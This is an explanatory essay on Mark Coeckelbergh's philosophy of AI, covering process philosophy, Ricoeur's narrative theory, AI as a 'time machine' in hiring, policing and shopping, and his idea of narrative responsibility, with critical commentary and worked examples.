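# Mark Coeckelbergh on Narrative Responsibility and Time in Artificial Intelligence

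## Technology as process and as story

Mark Coeckelbergh is a philosopher of technology who writes mainly on the ethics and politics of robots and artificial intelligence (AI). According to the University of Vienna's *Mark Coeckelbergh*, he has been its Professor of Philosophy of Media and Technology since 2015 and has sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI. In two 2021 papers and a short 2023 book, *Digital Technologies, Temporality, and the Politics of Co-Existence*, he argues that people should see AI as a process, that they misunderstand it when they picture it as a thing, and that it takes part in the stories through which they make sense of their lives. He builds on this claim to argue that AI works as a "time machine" linking past, present and future, that humans have a "narrative responsibility" to make sense of it, and that people who use technology resemble performing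 dancers or musicians.

The process half of the claim comes from Henri Bergson and Alfred North Whitehead, two philosophers of the early twentieth century. The story half comes from Paul Ricoeur. Coeckelbergh and the philosopher Wessel Reijers had been applying Ricoeur's theory of narrative to technology since at least 2015.

### Things and processes

Most people think of technologies as objects, such as a hammer or perhaps a piece of software, and of AI as a robot or a self-driving car. Coeckelbergh finds the same habit among philosophers. Peter-Paul Verbeek studies what "things" do to the people who use them, and Luciano Floridi describes the world as a totality of informational objects that act on one another. Coeckelbergh traces both views to an old assumption of Western metaphysics, that the world is a collection of objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Process Philosophy*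 describes the strict version, "substance metaphysics", which holds that the basic units of reality are static and that each is what it is at any instant. On this view, a snapshot of the world would in principle leave out nothing essential.

Process philosophy holds that reality consists of becoming rather than of fixed objects. Its supporters, who usually trace it to the Greek thinker Heraclitus, understand all stability as the regular behaviour of something in motion. A candle flame, for example, keeps its shape only because wax goes on burning. Whitehead built the most complete system of this kind. Its smallest units are events he called "actual occasions", each of which draws together what has already happened and becomes material for the next. Coeckelbergh borrows little of this system, but he shares Whitehead's refusal to separate a world of facts from a world of experience and values.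 If the two were separate, engineers could say what an AI system is, and everyone else could only evaluate it afterwards.

The British philosopher P. F. Strawson thought that processes could not be the basis of a metaphysics. To talk about the world together, he argued, people must be able to pick out an item and identify it again later, and only material bodies are stable enough to support the shared framework of places and times that this requires. Process philosophers reply that fires and waterfalls have locations too, and that people naturally say a trickle of water stopped for a minute and came back. Strawson also assumed, without argument, that the things we ordinarily talk about could not turn out to be processes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that the process philosophers' reply keeps their view viable but does not prove it.

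AI is harder to describe as a process than a waterfall is, because a trained model is a file of numbers that can stay exactly the same from one use to the next. Coeckelbergh can accept this and still make the weaker claim that nobody can tell from the file alone what the AI is, because that depends on how people made it and what they do with it. A reader can accept this claim as advice about describing technology without deciding what reality consists of. Coeckelbergh has stayed interested in process philosophy, and his list of forthcoming books includes a collection on its relation to technology that he is editing with M. T. Young.

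### Measured time and lived time

Bergson called time as people live it duration (*durée*), and he explained it by contrast with counting. A farmer who counts a flock of sheep ignores the differences between the animals and treats each as one unit in its own place. Clocks and calendars divide time in the same way, into equal and separate units. Bergson held that in lived time, moments run into one another and each carries the earlier ones with it, so no two are alike.

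The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henri Bergson* (2004) describes several images Bergson used for duration. A tape winding from one spool to another shows the future shrinking as the past grows, but all stretches of the tape are alike. A colour spectrum has variety, but its shades lie side by side. An elastic band being drawn out from a point comes closest, provided one attends to the stretching and not to the line. Bergson found even this image incomplete because a static image cannot show duration's movement.

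Coeckelbergh gives the example of a self-driving car. A scientific description presents the ride as a succession of moments in which the AI does one thing at time t1, such as registering a cyclist, and another at t2, such as braking. The passenger can experience the ride as a flow, in which unease at a junction passes into relief on the other side. Following Bergson, Coeckelbergh holds that this duration is real, not merely a feeling, and that people produce measured time from it with their instruments. He does not discard the measurements. The car's log and the passenger's experience belong to one process. For example, a nervous passenger who grabs the wheel adds an entry to the log.

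Moving from process to story raises a difficulty, because Bergson thought that language and concepts break duration up, and that people grasp it only by attending to experience before they put it into words. Ricoeur denied that people have such direct access, even to themselves. Coeckelbergh draws on both but sides with Ricoeur here, holding that AI enters daily life only through interpretation and narration. A strict follower of Bergson could object that the passenger's story about her ride breaks the ride up just as the log does.

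### Ricoeur's theory of narrative

Ricoeur (1913–2005) worked in hermeneutics, the study of interpretation and understanding, which began with texts and later extended to human life and technology. He also distinguished two kinds of time: the succession of hours and dates, and the time of past, present and future in which people remember and expect. The sentence "today is my birthday" uses both. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Ricoeur (1913—2005)* explains that he thought only narrative could unite the two. It does so through emplotment, his term for the way a plot organises characters, motives and events into a meaningful whole. He developed the idea from Aristotle, who defined plot as the arrangement of incidents, and divided the work of narrative into three stages. The story of a woman called Ana, who misses a train and arrives late for a job interview, can illustrate all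 three.

**Prefiguration** is the understanding people bring to a story before anyone tells it. Ana's friends know what an interview is and why lateness counts against a candidate. They can ask who did what and why, understand that a suit stands for seriousness, and can follow a sequence of actions.

**Configuration** is the stage at which emplotment takes place. In clock order, Ana's day is a list of events: she queues for coffee at 8.05, the train doors close at 8.14, she arrives twenty minutes late, and at five the company rings to turn her down for the job. When she tells a friend about it that evening, she begins with the phone call, goes back to the coffee, spends a long time on the closing doors and skips the journey. In her story, the coffee that meant nothing at 8.05 is the reason she has no job. She has turned a sequence of events into what the encyclopedia calls "one thing because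 of another".

This "because" is loose. Ricoeur held that a historian explains an event by working backwards to the conditions it required, which may not have been nearly enough to guarantee it. Ana would have caught the train if she hadn't bought coffee, but other people in the queue bought coffee and still caught it. People following a story must find its ending acceptable, but they need not have been able to predict it.

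**Refiguration** happens when the story affects the lives of the people who tell or hear it. Ana's friend leaves home early for her own interview, and Ana starts to think of herself as careless. A month later Ana finds a better job and retells the story as a lucky escape, in which the coffee plays a different role. She and her friend bring whatever they have learned from the story to the next one about an interview, so the third stage leads back to the first.

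Some philosophers, such as Galen Strawson, deny that experience must take narrative form. On Strawson's view, Ana simply lived her morning and made a story of it later. Ricoeur's followers can answer that, while still on the platform, she already understood "being late for an interview" as part of a possible story. The strength of this answer depends on whether such everyday understanding counts as narrative, and the same question arises for technology.

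### From texts to technologies

Ricoeur wrote little about technology and tended to keep technical reasoning apart from the human world of history and fiction. David Kaplan suggested in 2006 that people can nevertheless read a technology much as they read a text. Coeckelbergh and Reijers went further in a 2016 paper. They thought that philosophers of technology had lost sight of language and social life in turning to concrete artefacts, and they proposed that technologies also do some of the configuring, by organising events together with their users.

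Coeckelbergh and Reijers's simplest example is driving a car. A driver gets in, adjusts the seat and mirrors, starts the engine, checks the fuel gauge and pulls away. The car's design suggests these events and fixes part of their order, since the engine must start before the car can leave. The driver may set the seat and mirrors in any order, and they take this freedom as a sign of the part of narrative that does not depend on chronology. This seems too quick, since a recipe also has steps that a cook can swap, and Ricoeur meant something more, the relation of a part to the whole. They also observe that adjusting a mirror makes sense only as part of driving, and of driving well, with attention to other people on the road, which is closer to what Ricoeur meant.

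They then sort technologies by how much of the organising the technology does, compared with the people around it, and by how close the resulting story stays to actual people and their actions. The second criterion comes from Ricoeur's work on history. He used the term "quasi-characters" for collective actors, such as the countries in "Germany attacked France". To explain the attack, a historian must go back to what particular people decided. The two criteria yield four categories, each with an example.

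| | **Engaging** (close to actual people and events) | **Abstracting** (quasi-characters take their place) |
|---|---|---|
| **Passive** (people author most of the story) | A wooden bridge | A hydroelectric plant |
| **Active** (the technology does much of the organising) | A video game | Electronic money |

The bridge and the power plant both come from Martin Heidegger's essay on technology, where they stand on the Rhine. When the bridge was new, it actively arranged the dealings of merchants and armies. After some generations people took it for granted, though those who met on it still dealt with each other face to face. People also take the power plant for granted, but the story around it is about energy markets and grids. In a video game, the player's choices change the plot while the game limits what the player's character can do. Electronic trading is active as well, since algorithms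 carry out trades faster than any human could, but the screen shows funds, options and prices in place of buyers and sellers. Even dramatic events in electronic trading, such as the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, take place among numbers.

The categories are matters of degree, and Coeckelbergh and Reijers want researchers to classify a technology by studying how people use it. Its category can change while the object stays much the same, as when the bridge went from active to passive. The distinction between engaging and abstracting is less clear. A fight between invented characters counts as close to human action because the characters meet directly, as in a play, but a power plant with a real staff counts as remote from it.

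### What virtue ethics adds

Abstraction creates a moral problem because traders who see only prices do not see the people their trades affect. The 2016 paper noted this problem but left the ethics for later. Reijers and Coeckelbergh (2020) took up the ethics in *Narrative and Technology Ethics*, drawing on virtue ethics, the tradition that asks what kind of person to become and what makes a life good. They start from Alasdair MacIntyre, who tied the virtues to shared practices and to the unity of a life story. According to Sarkar's (2024) review in the *Journal of Posthumanism*, they find his idea of a practice too idealised for modern technology and think he never properly connected practice, life story and moral community.

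Ricoeur's theory is meant to connect single actions to a whole life. Actions form practices, practices belong to life plans, and life plans make up a life that someone can tell as a whole. The book takes its virtues, including honesty, humility, courage and care, from Shannon Vallor's work on technology, and its standard for a good life from Ricoeur: "aiming at the good life with and for others, in just institutions".

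In one of the book's examples, a criminal hacker who finds an unknown flaw in a government system may be as alert and skilful as a software engineer who builds something for the common good. Reijers and Coeckelbergh therefore distinguish the two by the place of their work in a longer story. Yet a hacker can also have a coherent life story and a community that admires it. The attack is wrong because it harms other people and just institutions, a standard that comes from Ricoeur's ethics rather than his theory of plots. Narrative helps someone see what a practice is part of, but deciding whether the practice is good requires a further judgement.

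The book turns this into a four-phase method for people who design technology. Designers describe a technical practice, interpret the stories in it, evaluate these against an idea of the good life, and prescribe changes. Sarkar notes that the authors try out the method on personalisation technology, which adapts a product to each user.

### Whether a bridge can tell a story

The 2020 book states the theory in its boldest form, claiming that technologies "tell stories" as novels and films do. A bridge does not tell stories in the ordinary sense, because it has no words, point of view or intentions.

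Coeckelbergh and Reijers defend calling technologies narrative partly by using the word "narrative" broadly. Ricoeur already counted paintings and conversations as narrative, and he found narrative understanding in geology and biology. He looked for characters and events organised into a whole, and a bridge helps to organise them when it brings together merchants from two banks. Coeckelbergh and Reijers also argue that technologies can be narrative to different degrees. A bridge is very different from a text, and they call it "passive" because people author most of its story. Coeckelbergh says explicitly that AI does not narrate as humans do, because it neither intends anything nor makes sense of anything. He calls it a co-narrator only because it helps to shape the stories that people live.

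The answer removes the absurdity, but such a wide sense of "story" covers a great deal. A river without a bridge also determines where merchants meet, because they have to cross at the ford, and few people would call the river a narrator. Coeckelbergh and Reijers partly concede this, writing in 2016 that their approach has most to offer on active technologies and perhaps less on passive ones, which existing theories can already handle. The bridge is therefore a less important test of the theory than systems that classify people, predict what they will do and recommend what should happen to them.

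## How AI connects past, present and future

Hiring software, crime forecasts and shopping recommendations all use records of what people have done to influence what happens to them next. Coeckelbergh discusses such systems in *Time Machines*, a paper published online in October 2021. He distinguishes three relations between AI and time. "The time of AI" means the stories people tell about AI. "AI in time" means the work of building and using AI, which takes up people's time. "AI-time" means the way AI shapes human time, and in this sense he calls AI a time machine.

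### Stories about AI

The grandest of the stories is the Singularity, in which machines surpass human intelligence, take control and spread into the universe. Coeckelbergh points out that it takes its "grammar" from Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Transistor counts alone cannot show that intelligence will grow at the same rate. But people who already accept the story see each new system as another step toward the Singularity, and Coeckelbergh gives the Go-playing program AlphaGo and the language model GPT-3 as examples. The historian Yuval Noah Harari tells a related story about machines that make humans obsolete, and some Marxists foresee a capitalism that runs on AI without people.

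Other stories are personal. Coeckelbergh imagines a woman whom an AI system fails to recognise. She finds this offensive and tells the incident as a story about how racist her society is. Other people may respond with stories about the police.

The philosopher Esther Keymolen used Ricoeur to study a documentary about AlphaGo. She found that Go gives the participants their roles in advance, that the film belongs to a longer history of contests between humans and machines, and that its plot resembles a tragedy. She concludes that explaining AI includes helping people interpret it as well as showing how it works. But neither kind of explanation can replace the other. The film can help a viewer understand what losing meant to a human champion, but not why the program chose one move over another.

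Coeckelbergh thinks such stories partly make AI what it is. People who believe in the Singularity may build different systems from people who don't, and a story about AI affects how its users treat it. He also says there is no "AI-in-itself" apart from experience and interpretation. This claim goes further than his examples support. The system fails to recognise the woman whether or not she tells a story about it, and her complaint depends on that. Stories can change how people interpret the failure and whether anyone fixes it.

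These stories also contain advice about AI. Someone who sees modern technology as a threat to human culture has a reason to resist AI, and someone who looks forward to superintelligence has a reason to speed up its development. In *Artificial Religion*, Coeckelbergh (2026) looks for the origins of these stories and connects the way people think about machines with Western religious narratives and existential needs.

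### Building AI as measured and lived time

A data science project usually follows a plan with dates for collecting data, analysing them and building a model. Coeckelbergh regards the plan as measured time, which managers divide into boxes so that they can control it. The people who do the work also live through that time, in the sense of Bergson's duration, and what they experience affects the result. Suppose a team has until Friday to clean a hospital's records, and late on Thursday a tired analyst deletes every incomplete file. The team finishes on schedule, but the deletion removes patients who moved house often or missed appointments, so the model will probably work less well for people like them.

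Coeckelbergh uses this view to ask when bias enters a system. It may enter through text that a team collects from the internet, or through a decision like the analyst's. An auditor could trace these steps without reading Bergson. But Coeckelbergh adds that people also set the steps and the deadlines, so others can criticise those too. In the hospital example, they could ask why the team had only until Friday.

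### Classification and the hold of the past

In AI-time, AI becomes a co-narrator of people's lives. For example, an AI system that reads medical scans gives the doctor and the patient roles in a story about images and probabilities. Coeckelbergh describes how AI does this through classification, prediction, decision and manipulation.

Coeckelbergh's example of classification is a hiring algorithm that a company trains on its past job interviews. If the interviewers usually rejected applicants who had taken years off to raise children, the algorithm learns to associate these gaps with rejection and gives new applicants who have them a low score. The company hires few of them, so next year's training data contain few examples of such people doing the job well. Even if the old interviewers have retired by then, their judgement still affects who works there. Coeckelbergh says that this is how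 AI can "fix us in the past".

### A prediction that changes what it predicts

As an example of prediction, Coeckelbergh describes a police force that sends more officers to an area where AI predicts more crime. The officers prevent some of the crime, which helps make the prediction false. He calls this a self-defeating prophecy. The police might never find out that this had happened, as an example with invented numbers shows.

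Two districts, Northside and Southside, each have 100 offences a year, but the police have recorded 60 in Northside and only 40 in Southside. An AI system trained on these records predicts more crime in Northside, and the police split their patrols 60:40. Suppose first that patrols don't affect how many offences occur, and that the police record offences in each district in proportion to its share of patrols. They again record 60 offences in Northside and 40 in Southside. Because these records match the prediction, the police keep the same split and the error persists.

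Patrols might also deter crime. If they cut offences in each district by a percentage equal to half its share of the patrols, offences would fall by 30 per cent in Northside and 20 per cent in Southside.

| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patrols | 60% | 40% |
| Recorded offences if patrols only record | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Recorded offences if patrols also deter | 42 of 70 | 32 of 80 |

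Northside now has less crime than Southside, so the prediction is false, as Coeckelbergh expects. But the police see only their records, which still show more crime in Northside. They could reasonably report that the prediction was accurate and that crime had fallen.

Deterrence eventually corrects the error. If the system learns only from the latest records, the next split is 42 to 32, or about 57:43. If each district would again have 100 offences without patrols, the split is still 52:48 after four years. A system that learned from all the years would take longer. But if deterrence were twice as strong, the police would record 24 offences in each district and the error would vanish after one year. So whether the prophecy visibly defeats itself depends on how strongly patrols prevent crime compared with how strongly they affect the records. A survey asking residents whether they had been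 victims could reveal the error immediately, because its results would not depend on where the officers had been.

Coeckelbergh welcomes a fall in crime but notes that residents may feel targeted and may connect the patrols with a longer history of discrimination. Northside residents would have reason to feel targeted, because their district began with no more crime than Southside, yet an offence there is one and a half times as likely to be recorded. Coeckelbergh adds that the same kind of system can bring back different pasts in different places, such as slavery in the United States or Leopold's rule in the Congo.

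### Parole decisions and shopping recommendations

Coeckelbergh sees an AI system that decides on parole as a character in the prisoner's story, an automated judge. It also helps to write that story and the history of the court, and its decisions become material for later systems. As with the patrols, this material is one-sided. The court can find out whether the prisoners it released committed new crimes, but not whether those it kept in prison would have done so, so its records won't show when the system was wrong to refuse parole.

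Coeckelbergh's example of manipulation is an online shop such as Amazon, which recommends products based on a customer's statistical profile. Here he calls AI a co-narrator of the customer's story. The contrast between character and co-narrator marks one practical difference, though it may otherwise look slight, since he thinks the automated judge co-writes a story too. A prisoner who knows that a system refused him parole can mention it when he tells his story and can try to appeal. A shopper who buys a tent after weeks of recommendations may remember only that she felt like going camping, and in that case she can't object to their influence.

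Recommendations are not always manipulative. A label such as "people who bought this stove also bought this tent" gives the shopper a reason she can weigh. The case for calling it manipulation is stronger when a shop uses her profile to find when she is least likely to think it over.

### What emerges from the process

Coeckelbergh also makes the stronger claim that neither the AI system nor the person exists in finished form before the process, and that both emerge from it. In the shopping case, what the AI is becomes clear only through the data work and marketing that lead to the manipulation. He compares the AI to a cake, which is more than the mixer used to make it. The customer may start out thinking of herself as an autonomous individual, but the process makes her into a manipulated consumer. If she protests, she begins a new process in which she has a different role.

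Coeckelbergh therefore argues that AI can get "hermeneutically out of control". He means that developers cannot settle what their system will come to mean, even when it works exactly as designed. For example, a company may build crime-forecasting software as a neutral planning aid, but residents of a neighbourhood may see it as continuing a history of police harassment.

The claim is convincing about roles, since nobody is a "high-risk offender" until someone has made the category and put people in it. It is harder to accept about people themselves, because the shopper had plans for her money before the shop profiled her, and anyone who says the shop wronged her has to appeal to something like those plans. Coeckelbergh could answer that her plans came out of earlier processes, such as her upbringing and her work. This is consistent with his process philosophy, but it also means that a particular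 person with her own aims existed before the marketing began. His view requires such a person, because he holds that people can resist these processes and create better ones.

### How AI differs from a text

Coeckelbergh compares AI with writing, the older technology that Ricoeur's theory was made for. Like AI, writing preserves the past, and Plato worried that people who relied on it would stop exercising their memories. Authors do not fully control how readers interpret their books, just as developers do not control what becomes of their systems. But Coeckelbergh also finds three differences between AI and writing.

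**Statistical knowledge.** AI turns what people do into data and calculates correlations and probabilities that nobody had in mind and that, with large datasets, nobody could have worked out. Writing, on a common view, only records what people already had in mind. Coeckelbergh contrasts AI's calculations with sedimentation, a term phenomenologists (philosophers who study experience) use for the way past experiences settle and affect how someone perceives the present. For example, a nurse who has seen many sick children may notice at once that something is wrong with the next one, while a model that flags the same child has only made a calculation. Coeckelbergh holds that the model does not interpret anything and that people interpret its results afterwards.

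**The belief that AI is neutral in meaning.** Readers expect to interpret a text, but people tend to see AI as a tool that has only the meaning its makers and users give it. Coeckelbergh thinks this is a mistake, since AI systems change the meanings people live with. This difference between AI and writing is therefore a difference in how people regard them, and it would disappear if people corrected the mistake.

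People who interpret an ancient text usually want it to matter to readers now and to affect how they go on to live. Coeckelbergh argues that AI prevents this kind of dialogue with the past and risks closing off the future, because it assesses people by things they can no longer change, such as their ethnic origin or what they once wanted. The contrast depends a good deal on how people use the information. A judge can also hold an old conviction against someone after reading it in a paper file, and a social worker can respond to a risk score by asking a family what has changed.

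### Whether the differences survive language models

The systems Coeckelbergh had in mind in 2021 mostly produced scores, labels and rankings. A language model produces text, so his statement that AI yields numbers and not linguistic knowledge no longer describes what its users receive. It still describes part of how the model works, since the model calculates probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one). The model learned to do this from an enormous amount of writing.

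Coeckelbergh also thought that humans had to translate statistical knowledge into something people could relate to their lives. Language models now do much of this translation. A parole board that receives a risk score of 0.7 has to ask what the number means. If it instead receives a fluent paragraph about a prisoner's "pattern of impulsive choices", it may wrongly assume that a person has already interpreted the data.

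Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Computational hermeneutics*, would dispute the "nobody". They call generative AI systems "context machines" and argue that these systems interpret, though not as humans do. Their main technical example is attention, which a language model uses to adjust its representation of each token based on other tokens. They compare this with the hermeneutic circle, in which a reader uses the parts of a text to understand the whole and the whole to understand the parts.

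The comparison is closer than any that could be made for a hiring score, but in GPT-type models attention runs only backwards, from later tokens to earlier ones. Someone who finishes a detective novel understands the butler's first remark differently. The model does not revise its representation of the remark, although it can draw on the remark again as it processes the ending. Whether this counts as interpretation depends partly on whether the text must matter to the interpreter. In 2021, Coeckelbergh assumed that it must, since he denied that AI makes sense of anything.

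His later work with the philosopher David Gunkel makes the boundary between AI and text harder to draw. In *Communicative AI*, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2025) ask whether language models are authors and whether they mean the end of writing as people know it. According to the summary in Noema's *David J. Gunkel*, Gunkel argued in a June 2025 essay that a text's meaning does not depend on who wrote it, even if the author is not human. If he is right, a paragraph from a language model can mean as much as the same paragraph from a person, despite the lack of human experience behind it. That experience can still matter in other ways. For example, "I was there and saw the accident" is worthless as testimony from a language model, even though it means the same thing as when a person says it.

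Coeckelbergh has also shifted some of his attention from stored knowledge to what people do with AI. The University of Vienna's *Publications* page lists his 2026 paper *AI Rituals*, which, according to its subtitle, gives a "performative-communicative" account of creativity and meaning-making with generative AI. This approach suits chatbots because much of a reply's meaning depends on the exchange around it.

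The claim about orientation to the past needs more revision. A language model learns from text that people have already written, and Farrell (2026), in *Agentic AI is myth set in motion*, describes what the model represents as "frozen written knowledge". But people can talk with it. A job applicant can't tell a scoring algorithm why she stopped working for six years, but she can tell a chatbot, which will use her explanation in its answer. This kind of AI therefore no longer prevents dialogue in the way Coeckelbergh described. However, her explanation usually doesn't change the underlying model, so the next applicant with a gap in employment may have to explain it from scratch.

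A system that remembers its users raises the opposite problem. If she once told it that she hated managing people, it may keep leaving management jobs out of its suggestions after she has changed her mind. The Carlsberg Foundation's *Narrative identity in agentic AI* (2025) describes an Aarhus University research project on whether the picture AI agents form of the people they act for fits the life stories those people tell about themselves.

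Language models can also change how people see the past. Morson and Ottino (2026) argue that AI's deeper effect comes from its power to reorganise the past into coherent stories, which make outcomes look inevitable. Such stories, they say, are selective but not necessarily false. If the owner of a failed restaurant asks a chatbot what went wrong, it can arrange the rent, the menu and a bad review into a story that leads straight to the closure. Human storytellers do this too. The danger is that the owner mistakes the first plausible story for the explanation. In 2021 Coeckelbergh worried that AI would tie people to their past records, and a language model's stories may also lead them to believe that things could not have gone otherwise.

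### Letting affected people into the process

Coeckelbergh wants to turn AI towards the future. He writes that people can resist systems that repeat old bias, or call for "different time machines" that avoid or even repair it. He would also like the stories of people affected by AI to become part of its development. At present, these people mostly criticise a system in the media after its release or use a legal right of reply, which he thinks usually comes too late. He proposes a "political hermeneutics of AI", in which scientists would go beyond explaining their findings and work out with the public what statistical results mean and how much weight they should have.

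In the policing example, residents of Southside know about burglaries that no officer recorded, and residents of Northside know how often officers stop people there. If the police heard from both groups before training the system, they would learn about a gap in the records that the system can't detect. They would need to ask again every year because patrols keep changing what the records contain.

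In a related proposal, Kommers and colleagues want tests of generative AI to run over several exchanges, include the people who use a system, and measure the cultural setting as well as the output. They cite a test of cultural expectations that draws on more than 10,000 human annotations as a sign that this is feasible. But annotators usually judge a system that someone else has already built, whereas Coeckelbergh wants people to have a say before it is built.

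Coeckelbergh does not explain how to choose between conflicting stories. A Northside teenager may want fewer patrols on her street, while a shopkeeper on the same street who has been robbed twice may want more. Making time to hear both would improve the decision, but someone would still have to decide where the officers go.

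## The responsibility to make sense of AI

When an AI system harms someone, people usually ask who is responsible. Coeckelbergh thinks people also have another kind of responsibility, to make sense of what happened. He develops this idea in *Narrative responsibility and artificial intelligence*, published online in December 2021 and in print in 2023. It builds on an earlier paper about who must answer for the decisions people make with AI.

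### Control, knowledge and the right to an answer

The earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (2019), starts from two conditions that go back to Aristotle. People are responsible for an action only if they have enough control over it and know what they are doing. Automation can weaken both control and knowledge. The user of a self-driving car may have no time to brake, and a judge who relies on a risk score may not know how the software produced it. Aristotle's list of things a person may be ignorant of includes the instrument they use, which Coeckelbergh says philosophers often overlook.

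Coeckelbergh assumes that machines cannot be responsible, because they lack freedom and consciousness, so responsibility has to fall on people. It is often hard to say which people. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, responsibility could have fallen on the software developers, the carmaker, Uber, the car's user, the pedestrian or the state regulator. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and Coeckelbergh adds a problem of "many things". In the crash of Lion Air flight 610, for example, a faulty sensor may have interacted badly with the flight software. Investigators have to find out who made and maintained each part and how the parts affected one another.

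Coeckelbergh's main point concerns the people affected by a decision, whom he calls "responsibility patients". If a bank refuses someone a loan on an AI system's advice, it should be able to tell her why. The banker needs the explanation to know what he is doing, and the applicant needs it because she is entitled to reasons. On this view, the purpose of explainable AI is to help people explain their decisions to others. Nobody expects a human decision-maker to list every cause of a decision, so the banker can select what the applicant needs to know. This makes it easier to provide an explanation, but it also lets the bank select the reasons that make it look best.

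### Four kinds of responsibility

In the 2021 paper, Coeckelbergh places these ideas in a wider scheme and adds hermeneutic responsibility.

| Responsibility | Meaning | Knowledge needed | Trouble from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Causal** | Having brought about an outcome | Causes and effects | AI supplies correlations and probabilities, and many people and things contribute to what it does |
| **Moral** | Being open to praise or blame for an action | Reasons for acting, and what one is doing | Automation reduces control, and profiling makes manipulation easier |
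| **Relational** | Having to answer to the people one affects | Social roles, power, and what those people need to hear | Nobody may be able to explain a decision to them |
| **Hermeneutic** | Having to make sense of oneself and one's world | How to interpret events, usually by telling stories | People must find a place for statistics in their lives, and AI helps to shape their stories |

A small child who breaks a vase is causally but not morally responsible. Coeckelbergh treats relational responsibility as a part of moral responsibility that philosophers tend to neglect, and names it separately to draw attention to it.

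Coeckelbergh seems to overstate the trouble with causal responsibility. A model that predicts engine failures may find only correlations, but investigators can still establish what part it played in an accident, for example that the airline ignored its warning and the engine then failed.

Hermeneutic responsibility differs from the others because people owe it mainly to themselves, as individuals or as communities. Coeckelbergh says that others cannot demand it or blame someone for lacking it. It usually takes the form of narrative responsibility, in which people organise what has happened into a story, a process called emplotment. He says they can do this through means such as novels, films and games.

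### What an investigation leaves undone

Coeckelbergh's example is an air crash that kills more than 300 people. Suppose investigators find that a sensor sent a false reading, that the flight software pushed the nose down, and that the pilots could not override it in time. These findings establish causal responsibility. The investigators also find that managers knew about the risk and kept it out of the pilots' manual. The managers are morally responsible, since they had control and knowledge. They then meet the families, admit what they did and answer questions, as relational responsibility requires.

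Mara, whose brother died in the crash, may accept all this and still not know how to live with it. She had persuaded him to take that flight so that he would be home for her birthday. Even if the investigators tell her that she did nothing wrong and she believes them, she still has to work out what her birthday means now, and how to talk about her brother's life without making everything in it lead up to the crash. Coeckelbergh calls this remaining problem a "hermeneutic gap". Stories can help her close it, though he doesn't guarantee that they will.

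Communities face the same kind of task. A country with a colonial past may have to apologise and prevent new injustices, but Coeckelbergh thinks its people also need to decide how that past belongs to their present. As part of this task, people can imagine several stories about the future, such as different ways of living together, before they choose one.

A story can make sense and still mislead. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Boeing dismissed its chief executive. As MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* points out, the underlying safety failures persisted, and in 2024 a door plug blew off another 737 MAX in flight. A story about one bad leader supplies a culprit and an ending, but it can distract people from the other causes. Coeckelbergh says moral and narrative responsibility depend on each other. The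 investigation cannot replace Mara's story, but it gives her and the public reasons to reject some stories.

### A life story partly written by a company

Coeckelbergh gives the everyday example of a health app that schedules a user's runs, meals and yoga. The app helps write the story of the user's day and may also change the stories the user tells about himself.

Suppose Daniel's app sets a target of 10,000 steps a day and shows how many days in a row he has reached it. On the sixtieth day he sits with his father in hospital and hardly walks, so the count resets to zero. By evening he thinks of it as the day he failed. The company that made the app, not Daniel, has chosen what counts as success or failure. It also has its own reason to choose this plot, since people who want to keep a streak going open the app every day.

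Coeckelbergh worries that people may live a story that programmers, companies or governments have written, without fully knowing it. Daniel can still revise his story. If he decides that this was the day he was there for his father, he is exercising what Coeckelbergh calls narrative responsibility. A simple pedometer with a fixed target could have had the same effect on him, so the example doesn't depend entirely on AI. But an AI system can adjust its targets and messages to each user, so Daniel can't easily compare his with anyone else's, and this makes the company's influence harder to notice.

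### The argument step by step

Coeckelbergh does not number the steps of his argument, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. People cannot avoid interpreting their lives and their world.
2. They do this mainly through stories.
3. A story's meaning is complete only when it changes how someone understands their experience.
4. AI has no experience.
5. So people have to make sense of things themselves, even when AI contributes to their stories.
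6. If they neglect this task, companies and governments may write their stories for them.

Coeckelbergh adapts Sartre's claim about freedom to say that people are "condemned to make sense". Whether this is true depends on what counts as making sense. Some people never look for meaning in a loss and simply call it bad luck and carry on. If calling it bad luck counts as an interpretation, the claim holds, but then hardly anyone can fail to make sense of things, and Coeckelbergh clearly thinks that people can. If making sense means finding a story one can live with, people can certainly fail, but some also get by without looking for one.

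Galen Strawson doubts that experience must take narrative form, which challenges the second step. The argument can survive this because Coeckelbergh says only that people usually make sense of things through stories. Someone who copes with grief by playing the piano instead of telling a story still has to do the coping herself.

The third step is Ricoeur's refiguration. A language model can write the story, but on this view a person has to complete its meaning.

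Coeckelbergh assumes the fourth step without arguing for it. He says that AI as people know it lacks consciousness, and leaves aside whether it might become conscious. In the 2019 paper he even left open whether the reason machines cannot be responsible is their nature or a social convention. He does offer another reason to think machines cannot make sense of things, taken from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus: doing so requires practical, bodily knowledge that nobody can fully put into formal rules. *Hermeneutics as impediment to AI in medicine* (2025) makes a related argument that AI could replace doctors only if human language conveyed meaning without relying on anything beyond the text.

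For individuals, the argument depends less on the assumption about consciousness than Coeckelbergh suggests. Mara's cousin is conscious, but he cannot come to terms with her brother's death for her either, because the loss is hers. A conscious AI would be in the same position. The assumption matters more for communities. If a society has to make sense of its own past, a conscious AI that lived in that society might have some claim to take part as a member.

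### What people can and cannot hand over

Coeckelbergh describes hermeneutic responsibility as a "have to", not an "ought to". Yet he urges people to take it up, which is odd if they cannot avoid it, and he wants schools and universities to teach developers and citizens to question popular stories about AI. He also concludes that the work "cannot and should not" be outsourced, but warning against outsourcing it seems pointless if doing so is impossible.

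The two claims are compatible if they concern different things. Parents cannot avoid setting their children an example, but others can still urge them to set a good one. Similarly, people cannot completely delegate making sense, but they can give up the choice of story. Suppose Mara asks a chatbot to write her brother's eulogy. Only she can tell whether she recognises him in it. But if she is exhausted and reads out the first draft, she has let the chatbot's output determine which events represent his life, and her family may remember him by those events.

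This reading saves the conclusion, but it turns part of the "have to" into an "ought", which needs a reason. People have always taken stories from others. Coeckelbergh notes that many people once believed in a divine author of their lives, and Mara may find comfort in a funeral service she did not write. He replies that modern people want to be the first author of their lives, even if they cannot be the only one, but this describes a wish that some people don't share.

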